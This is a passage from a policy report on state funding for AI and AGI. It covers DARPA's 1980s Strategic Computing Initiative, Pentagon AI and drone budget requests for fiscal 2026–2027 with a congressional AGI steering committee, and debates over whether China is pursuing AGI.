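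Kahn had wanted a bigger budget since 1979, partly to make up for the cuts to basic research and partly because he thought several computing technologies were "ripe". Japan's announcement therefore gave him a way to sell an increase he already wanted. His September 1982 draft justified the spending by competition with Japan, but his May 1983 draft replaced Japan with the Soviet Union. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

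Britain reacted to the same announcement with a mainly industrial programme. Japan had invited the British to take part in the Fifth Generation project, but a government mission to Tokyo in October 1981 concluded that Britain would do better to copy the approach than to join. A committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, then drew up what became the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990. The government put up £200 million and expected companies to find another £150 million for work on microelectronics, software engineering, human-computer interaction and AI, which the programme called "intelligent knowledge based systems". This restored public funding for British AI research eleven years after Lighthill's report. The Ministry of Defence contributed, but the purpose was to revive a declining computer industry, and the programme had no equivalent of DARPA's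 military demonstrations.

The Japanese threat largely failed to materialise. The Fifth Generation project spent about ¥57 billion ($320 million), roughly a third of what DARPA spent in response. It trained good researchers and advanced logic programming, but ordinary commercial computers overtook its specialised machines and it failed in the market.

### A pyramid and a timetable

DARPA's plan of October 1983 arranged the work as a pyramid. Shared facilities, such as networks and a chip-making service, formed the base. The levels above were, in ascending order, microelectronics, new computer designs, AI, and three military applications. Each level was to supply what the next one needed.

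Kahn wanted to fund the lower levels and see what uses emerged. Cooper, who had to sell the programme, thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products they could picture, and he got his way. According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Roland and Shiman's history, DARPA hoped to win over the army with robotic vehicles, the navy with software for managing battles, and the air force with a "pilot's associate", a computer assistant for aircrew.

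These applications committed DARPA to producing inventions on a schedule. An unmanned reconnaissance vehicle, for example, was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners calculated that this would require an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied them 50 to 100 times a second. The planners conceded in one draft that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", whose timing could not be planned.

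Some experts said early on that the AI was not ready. A Pentagon advisory report on the programme, published in December 1984, a year after Congress approved the money, was generally favourable. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the research company MITRE, dissented. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe.

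The $1 billion had to cover AI, chips, shared facilities and parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. The May 1983 draft set aside $130.5 million, about 19% of the $689 million first phase, for the military applications. In the draft, universities were expected to receive 25% to 30% of the total and industry most of the rest. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

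Levin and Maas use the initiative as their example of a premature sprint, but it was large only by the standards of AI research. It cost more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades, but it averaged $100 million a year, less than 0.1% of the 1981 defence budget. The initiative is therefore weak evidence about what an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would achieve, and better evidence about how a state comes to fund AI and why it stops.

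### What the demonstrations achieved

The showpiece was a land vehicle built by Martin Marietta, an aerospace company. It was an eight-wheeled box about three metres high that carried a video camera and racks of computers. In May 1985 it followed a paved road near Denver for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace. DARPA said this was a hundred times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. A second demonstration that November added a sharp curve, a turn at a junction and a target of 10 kilometres an hour on the straight.

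Outside these tests the vehicle was easily confused. Roland and Shiman write that its vision failed when shadows fell on the road, when the low autumn sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac, or when trucks tracked dirt onto the surface. A sister vehicle at Carnegie Mellon sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads. The engineers found that no single program could follow every kind of road, so they wrote one that assumed flat ground, another for uneven ground, and a third that could also handle curves.

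The demonstrations made this worse. Martin Marietta had to avoid a public failure, so it developed what the next test required and passed over riskier methods that might have worked more widely. University researchers could rarely get time on the vehicle to try their own software, and Carnegie Mellon proposed building test vehicles from Chevrolet vans. DARPA had promised reconnaissance "in a dynamically changing environment" by 1993, but it had dropped that promise by 1987.

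The Pilot's Associate was meant to combine five expert systems, which would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. Air force engineers ran most of the project and used advice from flight crews to improve successive prototypes. The system ran in flight simulators but did not reach combat aircraft.

The naval battle management project worked more closely with its users. DARPA and the navy set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operations centre in Hawaii. The room received the same data as the headquarters but was isolated so that an error could not affect real ships. Officers tried out programs for tracking the fleet's readiness and comparing its strength with an enemy's, and developers revised the programs in response. A second system, for use aboard ship, continued an earlier Carnegie Mellon project to help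 run an aircraft carrier. Newell told a colleague that the earlier project had contained no AI.

Results also varied among the AI techniques behind the demonstrations. Speech recognition and the understanding of written English met or beat the plan's numerical targets, but computer vision fell far short. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker.

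Expert systems mattered most, because all three applications depended on them, but DARPA's plan for building them failed. It paid two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general-purpose tools that would let engineers produce an expert system for any subject. The tools had to make writing rules much faster. The 475 rules in MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken twenty person-years to produce, and at that rate the 30,000 rules DARPA eventually wanted would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Teknowledge delivered its tool late and with capabilities missing, and IntelliCorp never combined its separate advances into one product. Contractors went back to writing software for one task at a time.

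*ARPA and SCI*, an online review of the same history, argues that bureaucratic quarrels had little to do with this, since the faster chips and parallel computers arrived but nobody knew how to use them to improve expert systems. If that is right, a larger budget would have bought more hardware without making the systems much more intelligent.

### Why DARPA cut the AI research

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He had just published an essay arguing that AI had found no unifying principles, and that expert systems, when they worked, relied on clever programming for narrow tasks. On his first trip to the west coast, he had each contractor justify its funding in fifteen minutes or less. He told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no funding after their current contracts, and gave them until the end of fiscal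 1990 to produce whatever they could.

His doubts coincided with two other pressures. In 1985 Congress had passed a deficit-reduction law that essentially ended Reagan's military build-up and disrupted the programme's budget. The commercial market for AI was also collapsing, as ordinary workstations displaced specialised AI computers and start-ups disappointed their investors. DARPA kept the parts that were working, chiefly parallel computing, and renamed the effort "high performance computing". It replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a set of "grand challenges".

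The money came just over two years after Japan's announcement and was justified by a threat that DARPA's own leaders doubted. AI research began to lose that funding less than four years later, when a sceptical manager could point to unmet promises that had helped win over Congress. Some researchers had never expected the funding to last more than a few years. At a conference in 1985, one participant said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

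### DARPA's more favourable account

The programme's defenders point above all to DART, a logistics planning tool that the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said it repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI within a few months. He was judging his own agency's work, and *ARPA and SCI* remarks that the claim could just as well show how expensive wars are, how poor the earlier planning was, or how little DARPA had spent on AI. Still, the review reports that Roland and Shiman also credit DART with saving more than the whole initiative cost.

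Other benefits took longer or came from the lower levels of the pyramid. The land vehicles were of no use to the army at the time, but engineers later built on them to develop military robots and vehicles for the DARPA Grand Challenge, the desert race that helped start today's driverless car industry. The chip-making service, which DARPA had begun before the initiative, turned researchers' designs into working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, and its users included designers of early graphics processors.

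It is harder to say what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had backed networking research instead of AI.

Many of the programme's veterans believed that it had made a historic contribution to computing, and they wanted its historians to say so. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's book but never gave them full access to its files, and it withdrew its support before they had finished. When the historians asked DARPA staff to name one programme document that could be taken at face value, the staff could not think of any. This is a reason not to read too much into what officials now write about AGI in budget requests.

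### An open programme

DARPA kept very little of this work secret. It advertised for contractors in a public government newspaper, and one notice about computer vision drew 74 replies. Clint Kelly, who ran the land vehicle project, issued news releases and invited reporters to watch the test drives.

Openness served the programme's goals. Cooper needed Congress and the armed forces to see results, and he wanted companies to turn university research into products. He also insisted on competitive bidding, which meant telling potential bidders what DARPA wanted. The vision researchers' contracts required them to share information freely with one another because their software had to work together. Secrecy would have hindered all this, and DARPA's leaders had little to fear from a Japanese project they considered misguided.

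Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group of researchers worried about nuclear war, attacked DARPA's initiative for developing "killer robots". Many people also believed it was a disguised part of Reagan's missile defence programme.

Secrecy shaped the choice of vehicle. Kahn had first proposed an autonomous submarine, which would not have had to deal with roads or terrain. But the navy already had highly classified research on underwater navigation, so he reluctantly agreed to a vehicle for the army.

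## Has the prospect of AGI changed American defence spending?

DARPA had to promise Congress robot vehicles to get $1 billion for a decade of work on machine intelligence. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI and military networks in a single budget request. Most of that money would buy and run computers, and less than 4% would fund research on new AI methods. The defence law that mentions AGI orders a study of it but provides no money to build it.

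### The requests for 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time autonomy had its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. There is therefore no official category total for 2025 to compare it with. A senior defence official gave a breakdown in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*: $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles. Nearly all the rest was for supporting technology.

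Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced the autonomy money to 348 separate lines, 62 of them in procurement. Officials had added up everything that fitted that label, so the total can rise without any new money if they apply the label more widely.

The autonomy request for fiscal 2027 is about four times as large, at $54.0 billion. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists it beside the $58.5 billion for AI and for command and control, meaning the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. The main items in the $58.5 billion are:

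- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to fit AI that companies or the Pentagon have already developed into military systems and office work
- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and following a battle, and for a network that coordinates strikes
- $2.2 billion for "leading-edge" AI research and development.

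The AI Arsenal is a plan for government-owned supercomputers in protected data centres, which would serve the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon would rent commercial capacity when it needed more. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), officials complain that the department now buys AI chips piecemeal, in unconnected clusters. They want regional computing centres, a "strategic training core" and small containerised computers for units in the field. Of the $46 billion, $33.7 billion is for procurement and $12.3 billion is for operations, with nothing from the research accounts.

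The $350 billion mandatory request includes $39.2 billion of the autonomy money and the whole $46 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also lists drones and AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon sought mandatory money. Without those two sums, autonomy would get about $14.8 billion, not much more than in the 2026 request, and AI and command and control would get $12.5 billion. If Congress refused the mandatory money, most of the increase would disappear, even if it approved the entire ordinary defence budget.

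### Purchases labelled as research

The Pentagon's research accounts are a poor guide to how much AI research it pays for. Its largest drone programme, "Drone Dominance", would cost $53.6 billion, all of it under code 6.4, the research stage for prototypes. Of that, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems and assure manufacturers of demand. Another $14.4 billion would defend more than 250 sites and other targets against enemy drones, $13.5 billion would go on logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers, and $4.3 billion would train and support operators. The closest thing to AI research is $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous systems work together.

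The money would go to a small office that tests autonomous weapons. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the office's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, apparently the largest yearly increase for any defence programme or office.

Such items make the research budget appear to be booming. In the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), total research funding rises from $143.3 billion in fiscal 2025 to $210.4 billion in 2026 and $343.7 billion in the 2027 request. About $94 billion of the 2027 request is for Drone Dominance and a programme to strengthen supplies of critical minerals and weapons components.

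Funding for early-stage research, where work on more general AI would normally begin, has not boomed. Basic research falls from $2.7 billion in 2025 to $2.4 billion in 2026 and $2.1 billion in the 2027 request. Over the same period, the whole science and technology budget rises from $18.7 billion to $27.8 billion, then falls to $25.7 billion. Three army research lines with artificial intelligence in their names received $52 million in 2025 and $68 million in 2026, but the army requested nothing for them for 2027. It may have moved the work to other lines, though an official alarmed about AGI would be unlikely to drop the label.

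The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the fiscal 2026 request for AI research at $2.8 billion across all the agencies it covers, including DARPA. DARPA's share must be well below that, because the total also includes civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The council describes this research as a complement to what industry already does. The proposed AI Arsenal would cost about sixteen times the $2.8 billion request.

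### Contracts with four AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It is unclear how much of the possible $800 million the Pentagon has paid. Even the full amount would be small for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so the contracts gave the Pentagon little financial influence over what the companies built next.

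Official announcements contained little detail about what the Pentagon was buying. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from combat and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

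All four contracts also have an "information sharing" clause, under which the company and the Pentagon share information with each other. Biddle concludes that the deals went far beyond selling software. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told him the records appeared to be the first to set out the extent of the collaboration explicitly. So far the records include only one contract for work on classified networks, OpenAI's, and The Intercept is waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

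The contracts bring the labs' engineers close to military planners, which a government that feared AGI would value. But the terms Biddle quotes are for military tools, and none requires a company to make its models more general or to give the Pentagon control of them. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in public over one of these contracts. The dispute exposed the risk that a company selling AI will object to the buyer's terms. Owning the computers, as the AI Arsenal would allow, would remove only part of this risk, since the Pentagon would still need somebody's model to run on them.

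### The committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act began as a bill by Senator Mike Rounds. The bill's text, printed in July 2025, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The act that became law in December called it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" but kept AGI among its duties.

The committee's members are senior enough to turn concern about AGI into a funded programme. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries for procurement, research, intelligence and the budget.

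In the text that AGORA reproduces, Congress requires them to write a policy for adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI. They must also forecast the technologies that might lead to it, from frontier models to neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. They must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and plan defences against its use. Finally, they must work out how commanders would keep control of such systems and be able to override them, and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

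Congress told the secretary of defence to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and told the committee to meet at least every three months. On that schedule it should have met at least twice by December. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has set it up or that it has met. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the act does not require anyone to announce a meeting. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish all of it except any classified annex. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

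The Pentagon published its 2027 budget request about three weeks after the deadline for setting up the committee. Drafting a request of that size takes months, so the committee's findings cannot have shaped it.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. An amendment submitted to the House in June 2026 would direct the Pentagon's AI office to run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Like Section 1535, the amendment is about preparing for AGI regardless of who builds it.

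### The strategy, the renaming and the task force

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy with a broader aim. The strategy, headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", opens with President Trump's policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI. It accompanies a push to make the Pentagon an "AI-first" organisation. The strategy has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge it from the published text alone.

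The mandatory request includes $500 million for the strategy's "Pace Setting Projects", which would apply AI to cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. Companies already sell AI for much of this work. The projects are also meant to speed up work on the infrastructure, data and staffing that the rest of the department needs to use AI.

The September 2026 order that renamed AI "super intelligence" covers official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the order took over an existing technical term.

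The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", but said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. The visible change described in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) is that the office discloses less. Its redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy, and no longer lists other senior posts. In November, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven, the department's flagship AI system, and did not describe the office's current structure.

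Former officials told Vincent that Congress, contractors and troops needed to know who was accountable. An anonymous source said that several senior posts were empty, so the office may be hiding vacancies rather than a secret programme. Either way, outsiders have lost one way to check what the office works on.

In October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

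The task force is under an intelligence chief, but its membership and first steps only partly suggest that the government now sees AI mainly as a security matter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told AI labs to report incidents. Requiring such reports is closer to supervision than to a weapons programme. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at a White House event the week before Clayton's appointment, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

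| Date | Sum | Is AGI named? | What the money or order does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $13.4 billion requested for fiscal 2026 | Not in the published breakdown | Buys and develops drones and other autonomous systems |
| July 2025 | Up to $200 million for each of four companies | Not in the terms made public by The Intercept's reporting | Pays for prototypes of military AI tools |
| December 2025 | None for building AI | Yes | Section 1535 creates a committee to plan for AGI and report on it |
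| January 2026 | $500 million requested later for its projects | Not in its opening statement of aims | The strategy speeds up military use of AI |
| April 2026 | $58.5 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | Not in the plans for AI | Buys computing, adapts existing AI and funds some research |
| April 2026 | $54.0 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | Not in the summary of the request | Buys and develops drones and other autonomous systems |
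| September 2026 | None | "Super intelligence" stands for AI of any kind | Renames AI across the government, including the Pentagon's AI office |
| October 2026 | None announced | "Super intelligence" stands for AI of any kind | Clayton's task force coordinates federal AI policy |

### Belief in AGI

The best evidence that AGI has affected defence policy comes from Congress. A congressional commission called for a state AGI project in 2024, and a year later lawmakers put AGI into the defence act. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of officials gave odds of at least 10% that humans would lose control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. But officials who fear losing control of AI may not want the Pentagon to build more of it, and the survey does not show what the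 people who write budgets think.

Trump has said that many people consider "super intelligence" bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He uses the term for all AI, so the remark could express a belief in AGI or just enthusiasm for the industry.

The AI Arsenal is the only large item that could be a bet on AGI. An official who expected AGI within a few years would have little reason to buy specialised software that AGI would soon make obsolete. General-purpose computers would be a safer purchase because they could run whatever came next. A "strategic training core" could presumably train large models as well as adapt existing ones.

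These sums are too small for a race against the frontier labs, however. The $46 billion would cover several years, yet it is only about a quarter of what Alphabet alone planned to invest in 2026. To build AGI itself, the Pentagon would also need to pay researchers to find better methods, and it asked for only $2.2 billion for AI research.

Levin and Maas predicted that a state which came to believe in AGI would suddenly raise its spending. The 2027 request includes a sudden rise of more than two hundredfold for the office that handles drones, but today's drones don't require AGI, and armies already use them in large numbers.

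### Tools that already work

The Pentagon explains the drone money by pointing to recent wars. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters in April that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The mandatory request also refers to lessons from recent conflicts. Those conflicts could have led officials to make the same request even if they did not believe AGI was possible.

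The $6.8 billion for fitting existing AI into military systems likewise follows directly from policies to expand the use of that AI. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, already has a team helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps with their routine work. Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026, and the Pentagon's leaders ordered that it be made a permanent programme. The White House has also told the Pentagon to adopt advanced models from several vendors faster, according to *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco).

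Demand for working tools explains the AI Arsenal less well. The Pentagon wants to spend almost seven times as much on this infrastructure as on putting AI into its systems. Millions of queries from soldiers and clerks do need a lot of computing, and a shared system would waste less than scattered clusters. But officials must either expect use to grow enormously or plan to use the infrastructure for something more demanding, and the published justification is too vague to show which.

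### Rivalry with China

Deterring China is one of the four priorities in the 2027 budget, and in the overview book the Pentagon says it needs the AI Arsenal "to win the AI arms race". The passage does not name the opponent, but China is the obvious candidate. Trump and his staff also presented the renaming order as a way to counter adversaries advancing in the field. In Section 1535, Congress goes further and asks whether those adversaries are pursuing AGI.

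Rivalry can explain why a defence budget grows, but it explains less well why spending on AI should grow faster than other spending. In the briefing slides for the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), spending on buying ships rises by 46% and funding for air power by 26%, and both would be useful in a war with China. Something else must have persuaded officials to multiply the drone budget, most likely the drones' record in recent wars.

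Officials may also exaggerate a rival to get money they want anyway, as Robert Cooper did with Japan in 1983. Nothing in the 2027 documents shows that today's officials are doing the same, but phrases such as "AI arms race" are weak evidence of what they privately believe about China.

### Where the explanations overlap

The $46 billion for the AI Arsenal is not enough to distinguish between the three explanations, because the same computers could answer clerks' questions, analyse satellite pictures of Chinese ports or train a model that its builders hoped would become AGI. A detailed plan for the training core might help. If the Pentagon reserved most of the chips for a few very large training runs, belief in AGI would be a much more plausible explanation, but if it mainly ran models it had bought, the demand for working tools would be enough to explain the purchase.

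Belief in AGI and rivalry with China are also hard to separate in principle. An official might doubt that AGI is possible and still support spending on it in case China builds it. Such an official could support Section 1535 as readily as a believer could, because it covers both America's own use of AGI and an adversary's pursuit of it.

Secrecy obscures what some of the most relevant money is for. The mandatory request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", publicly described only as money to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Classified programmes in the research budget would grow from $37.2 billion in 2026 to $58.7 billion in 2027, for purposes the Pentagon does not disclose. Either sum could cover a secret AGI programme, but not one that tried to match the largest labs.

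Judging by the published record, the best explanation for the spending on drones and software is that the tools already work, and rivalry with China helps explain why the whole budget is growing. Belief in AGI has so far led to a committee and some proposals in Congress, but no identifiable spending on building it. The committee's report should include an estimate of the resources that advanced AI would require. This would give Congress its first official basis for deciding whether AGI needs its own budget.

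## What have China, Britain and other states done?

American advocates of a state AGI project usually justify it by pointing to China, but researchers who study Chinese policy disagree about whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI. National plans concentrate on spreading useful AI through the economy, while some cities and state institutes run smaller programmes whose stated goal is AGI. In 2026 Beijing began to restrict travel by some AI researchers and exports of some AI technology, but Chinese companies still publish their models' weights, so the secrecy is only partial. Britain buys AI for its armed forces and tests the frontier labs' models, but it has no publicly known programme to build AGI.

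### A phrase with two translations

Much of the disagreement is about the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能. Some translate it as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI", which could describe any chatbot that handles many kinds of task.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China's leaders want AGI. It first cites the government's 2017 AI plan, which included research on the theory of general AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted territory, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, to seize the advantage in AI. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 for using large models and AI agents in science, industry and government.

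*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) found very little about AGI in the same documents. The 2017 plan uses the phrase once, in passing. The AI+ plan does not refer directly to AGI, and neither did Xi in April 2025. The Jamestown article acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech also lacked the term, and infers the ambition from his calls for breakthroughs and for control of core technologies. The inference is weak, because a government that wanted only better industrial software might call for the same things.

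An official account of a 2023 Politburo meeting referred to general AI. The *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, later explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks. Chan concludes that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. But the passage Chan quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI", and describes a system that generalises as people do and solves new problems creatively. That is closer to AGI than Chan's translation suggests, although the newspaper's example, a system that combines text, images and speech, also fits the chatbots of the time.

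The phrase has appeared in a five-year plan too. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that this was nothing new and that "general-purpose" was the better translation. Someone replied that five-year plans carry more weight than the 2017 document because they usually affect who gets promoted. If so, officials also have a reason to use the plan's terms for work they were already funding.

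### Executives and officials

The heads of Chinese AI companies are much less ambiguous about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, using the English abbreviation. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI a certainty and a starting point for self-improving superintelligence. The Jamestown article treats Wu's remarks as a sign of what the party-state believes, but a chief executive also has reason to impress investors and recruits. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Liang and Wu as exceptions, though Chan found similar statements from the heads of three other companies.

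Chan suggests several reasons why officials have not adopted the same goal. They are less sure than many Americans that current methods will lead to AGI soon, and they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Chinese researchers also expect to catch up quickly if the United States reaches AGI first. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, has cited electric cars as a technology that Chinese teams copied and then improved.

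The belief that a state could copy the first AGI another country builds matters most for defence spending, because a government that holds it has much less reason to fund a rapid effort to build AGI first.

Attitudes to AGI in China may also have changed with events. At the national legislature's annual meeting in 2023, some delegates called for an AGI "moonshot". At the 2024 meeting, most delegates considered AGI a distant goal with little bearing on the economy, according to an account quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. Both meetings came before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which is when AGI began to look attainable in Beijing, according to the Jamestown article.

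### Local money for AGI

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) give more weight to what state laboratories study. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's leading state-funded AI institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, such as giving AI a body so that it learns from the physical world. An earlier CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, looked at Chinese scientific papers. Most were about routine applications, but enough dealt with possible precursors of AGI that CSET judged China's claims to be pursuing AGI "genuine".

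The best-known of these laboratories is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government set up in 2020 with backing from two national ministries. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city promised shared computing, open datasets and support for "new paths" to general AI, including systems modelled on the brain. Anhui province held a competition for more than 300 teams and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they based their projects in the province. In April 2025 Shanghai divided general AI into five subfields, including AI for science.

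Chan replies that such local plans closely resemble ordinary support for AI, since they cover the same computing, data and applications. That is fair for a contest about applications, but less so for the Beijing institute, because a city government that wanted only chatbots for its offices would have little reason to fund research on brain-inspired machines.

These programmes show that Chinese governments fund AGI research, but they fall well short of a race to build it. Much of the work is what the Pentagon would class as basic or applied research. The sums also look small beside private American spending. China's national AI investment fund, established in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), less than a twentieth of what Alphabet alone planned to invest in 2026. The fund is meant to support AI companies in general rather than AGI in particular.

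Chan proposes watching for three decisions by Beijing that would be hard to reconcile with a patient strategy: importing as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it can, taking over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stopping Chinese labs from publishing their best models. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these. It was limiting chip imports to protect its own manufacturers, and its national computing network was a long-term scheme to make better use of scattered data centres.

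The takeover of data centres is probably the best of these indicators, because a country short of chips would gain a lot from pooling them, as Berg and Ho found for the United States.

### The army and commercial models

The published writing of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) supports the view that China wants useful AI soon. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with the PLA, as well as statements by senior officers. PLA writers want AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, by connecting different branches and sources of information, having several AI agents work together and improving data transmission. They also write often about logistics.

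None of these aims requires AGI. Wang and colleagues also found that PLA decision-makers were starting to recognise that connecting everything will be difficult and could give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. Officers might write more about AGI if they thought it was imminent, but classified plans are unlikely to appear in open journals.

The PLA gets much of its AI from civilians under military-civil fusion, a policy that Xi made a national strategy in 2015. The policy aims to remove barriers between civilian and defence research, so that the armed forces can use commercial technology and companies can profit from military work. It encourages companies and universities to bid for defence contracts and share laboratories with military institutes. Not every Chinese AI company works for the military, but the policy makes it harder for outsiders to tell which ones do.

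Procurement notices give a partial view of AI work by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, CSET, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

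Anyone can download DeepSeek's published models, so a defence contractor could build one into a planning tool without dealing with the company. A tender that names DeepSeek therefore does not show that the company sold anything to the army. Military use could spread widely without any payment to the lab or any contract that would show how closely it works with the army.

### Permission to travel

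Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese government agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Such limits had previously applied mainly to executives of state companies, leading academics and scientists in sensitive fields.

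Bloomberg published a second report on 28 September. According to a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now also need permission to travel, even for short trips. The measures do not ban travel completely, and it is unclear whether they apply to the families of everyone under restriction. This report, too, relies on anonymous sources.

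The evidence for the legal powers behind the restrictions is firmer. China's cabinet, the State Council, published new exit rules in July that took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on importing or exporting technology. Citizens who do something illegal abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how China used these broad powers only once there were cases.

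### The export list of October 2026

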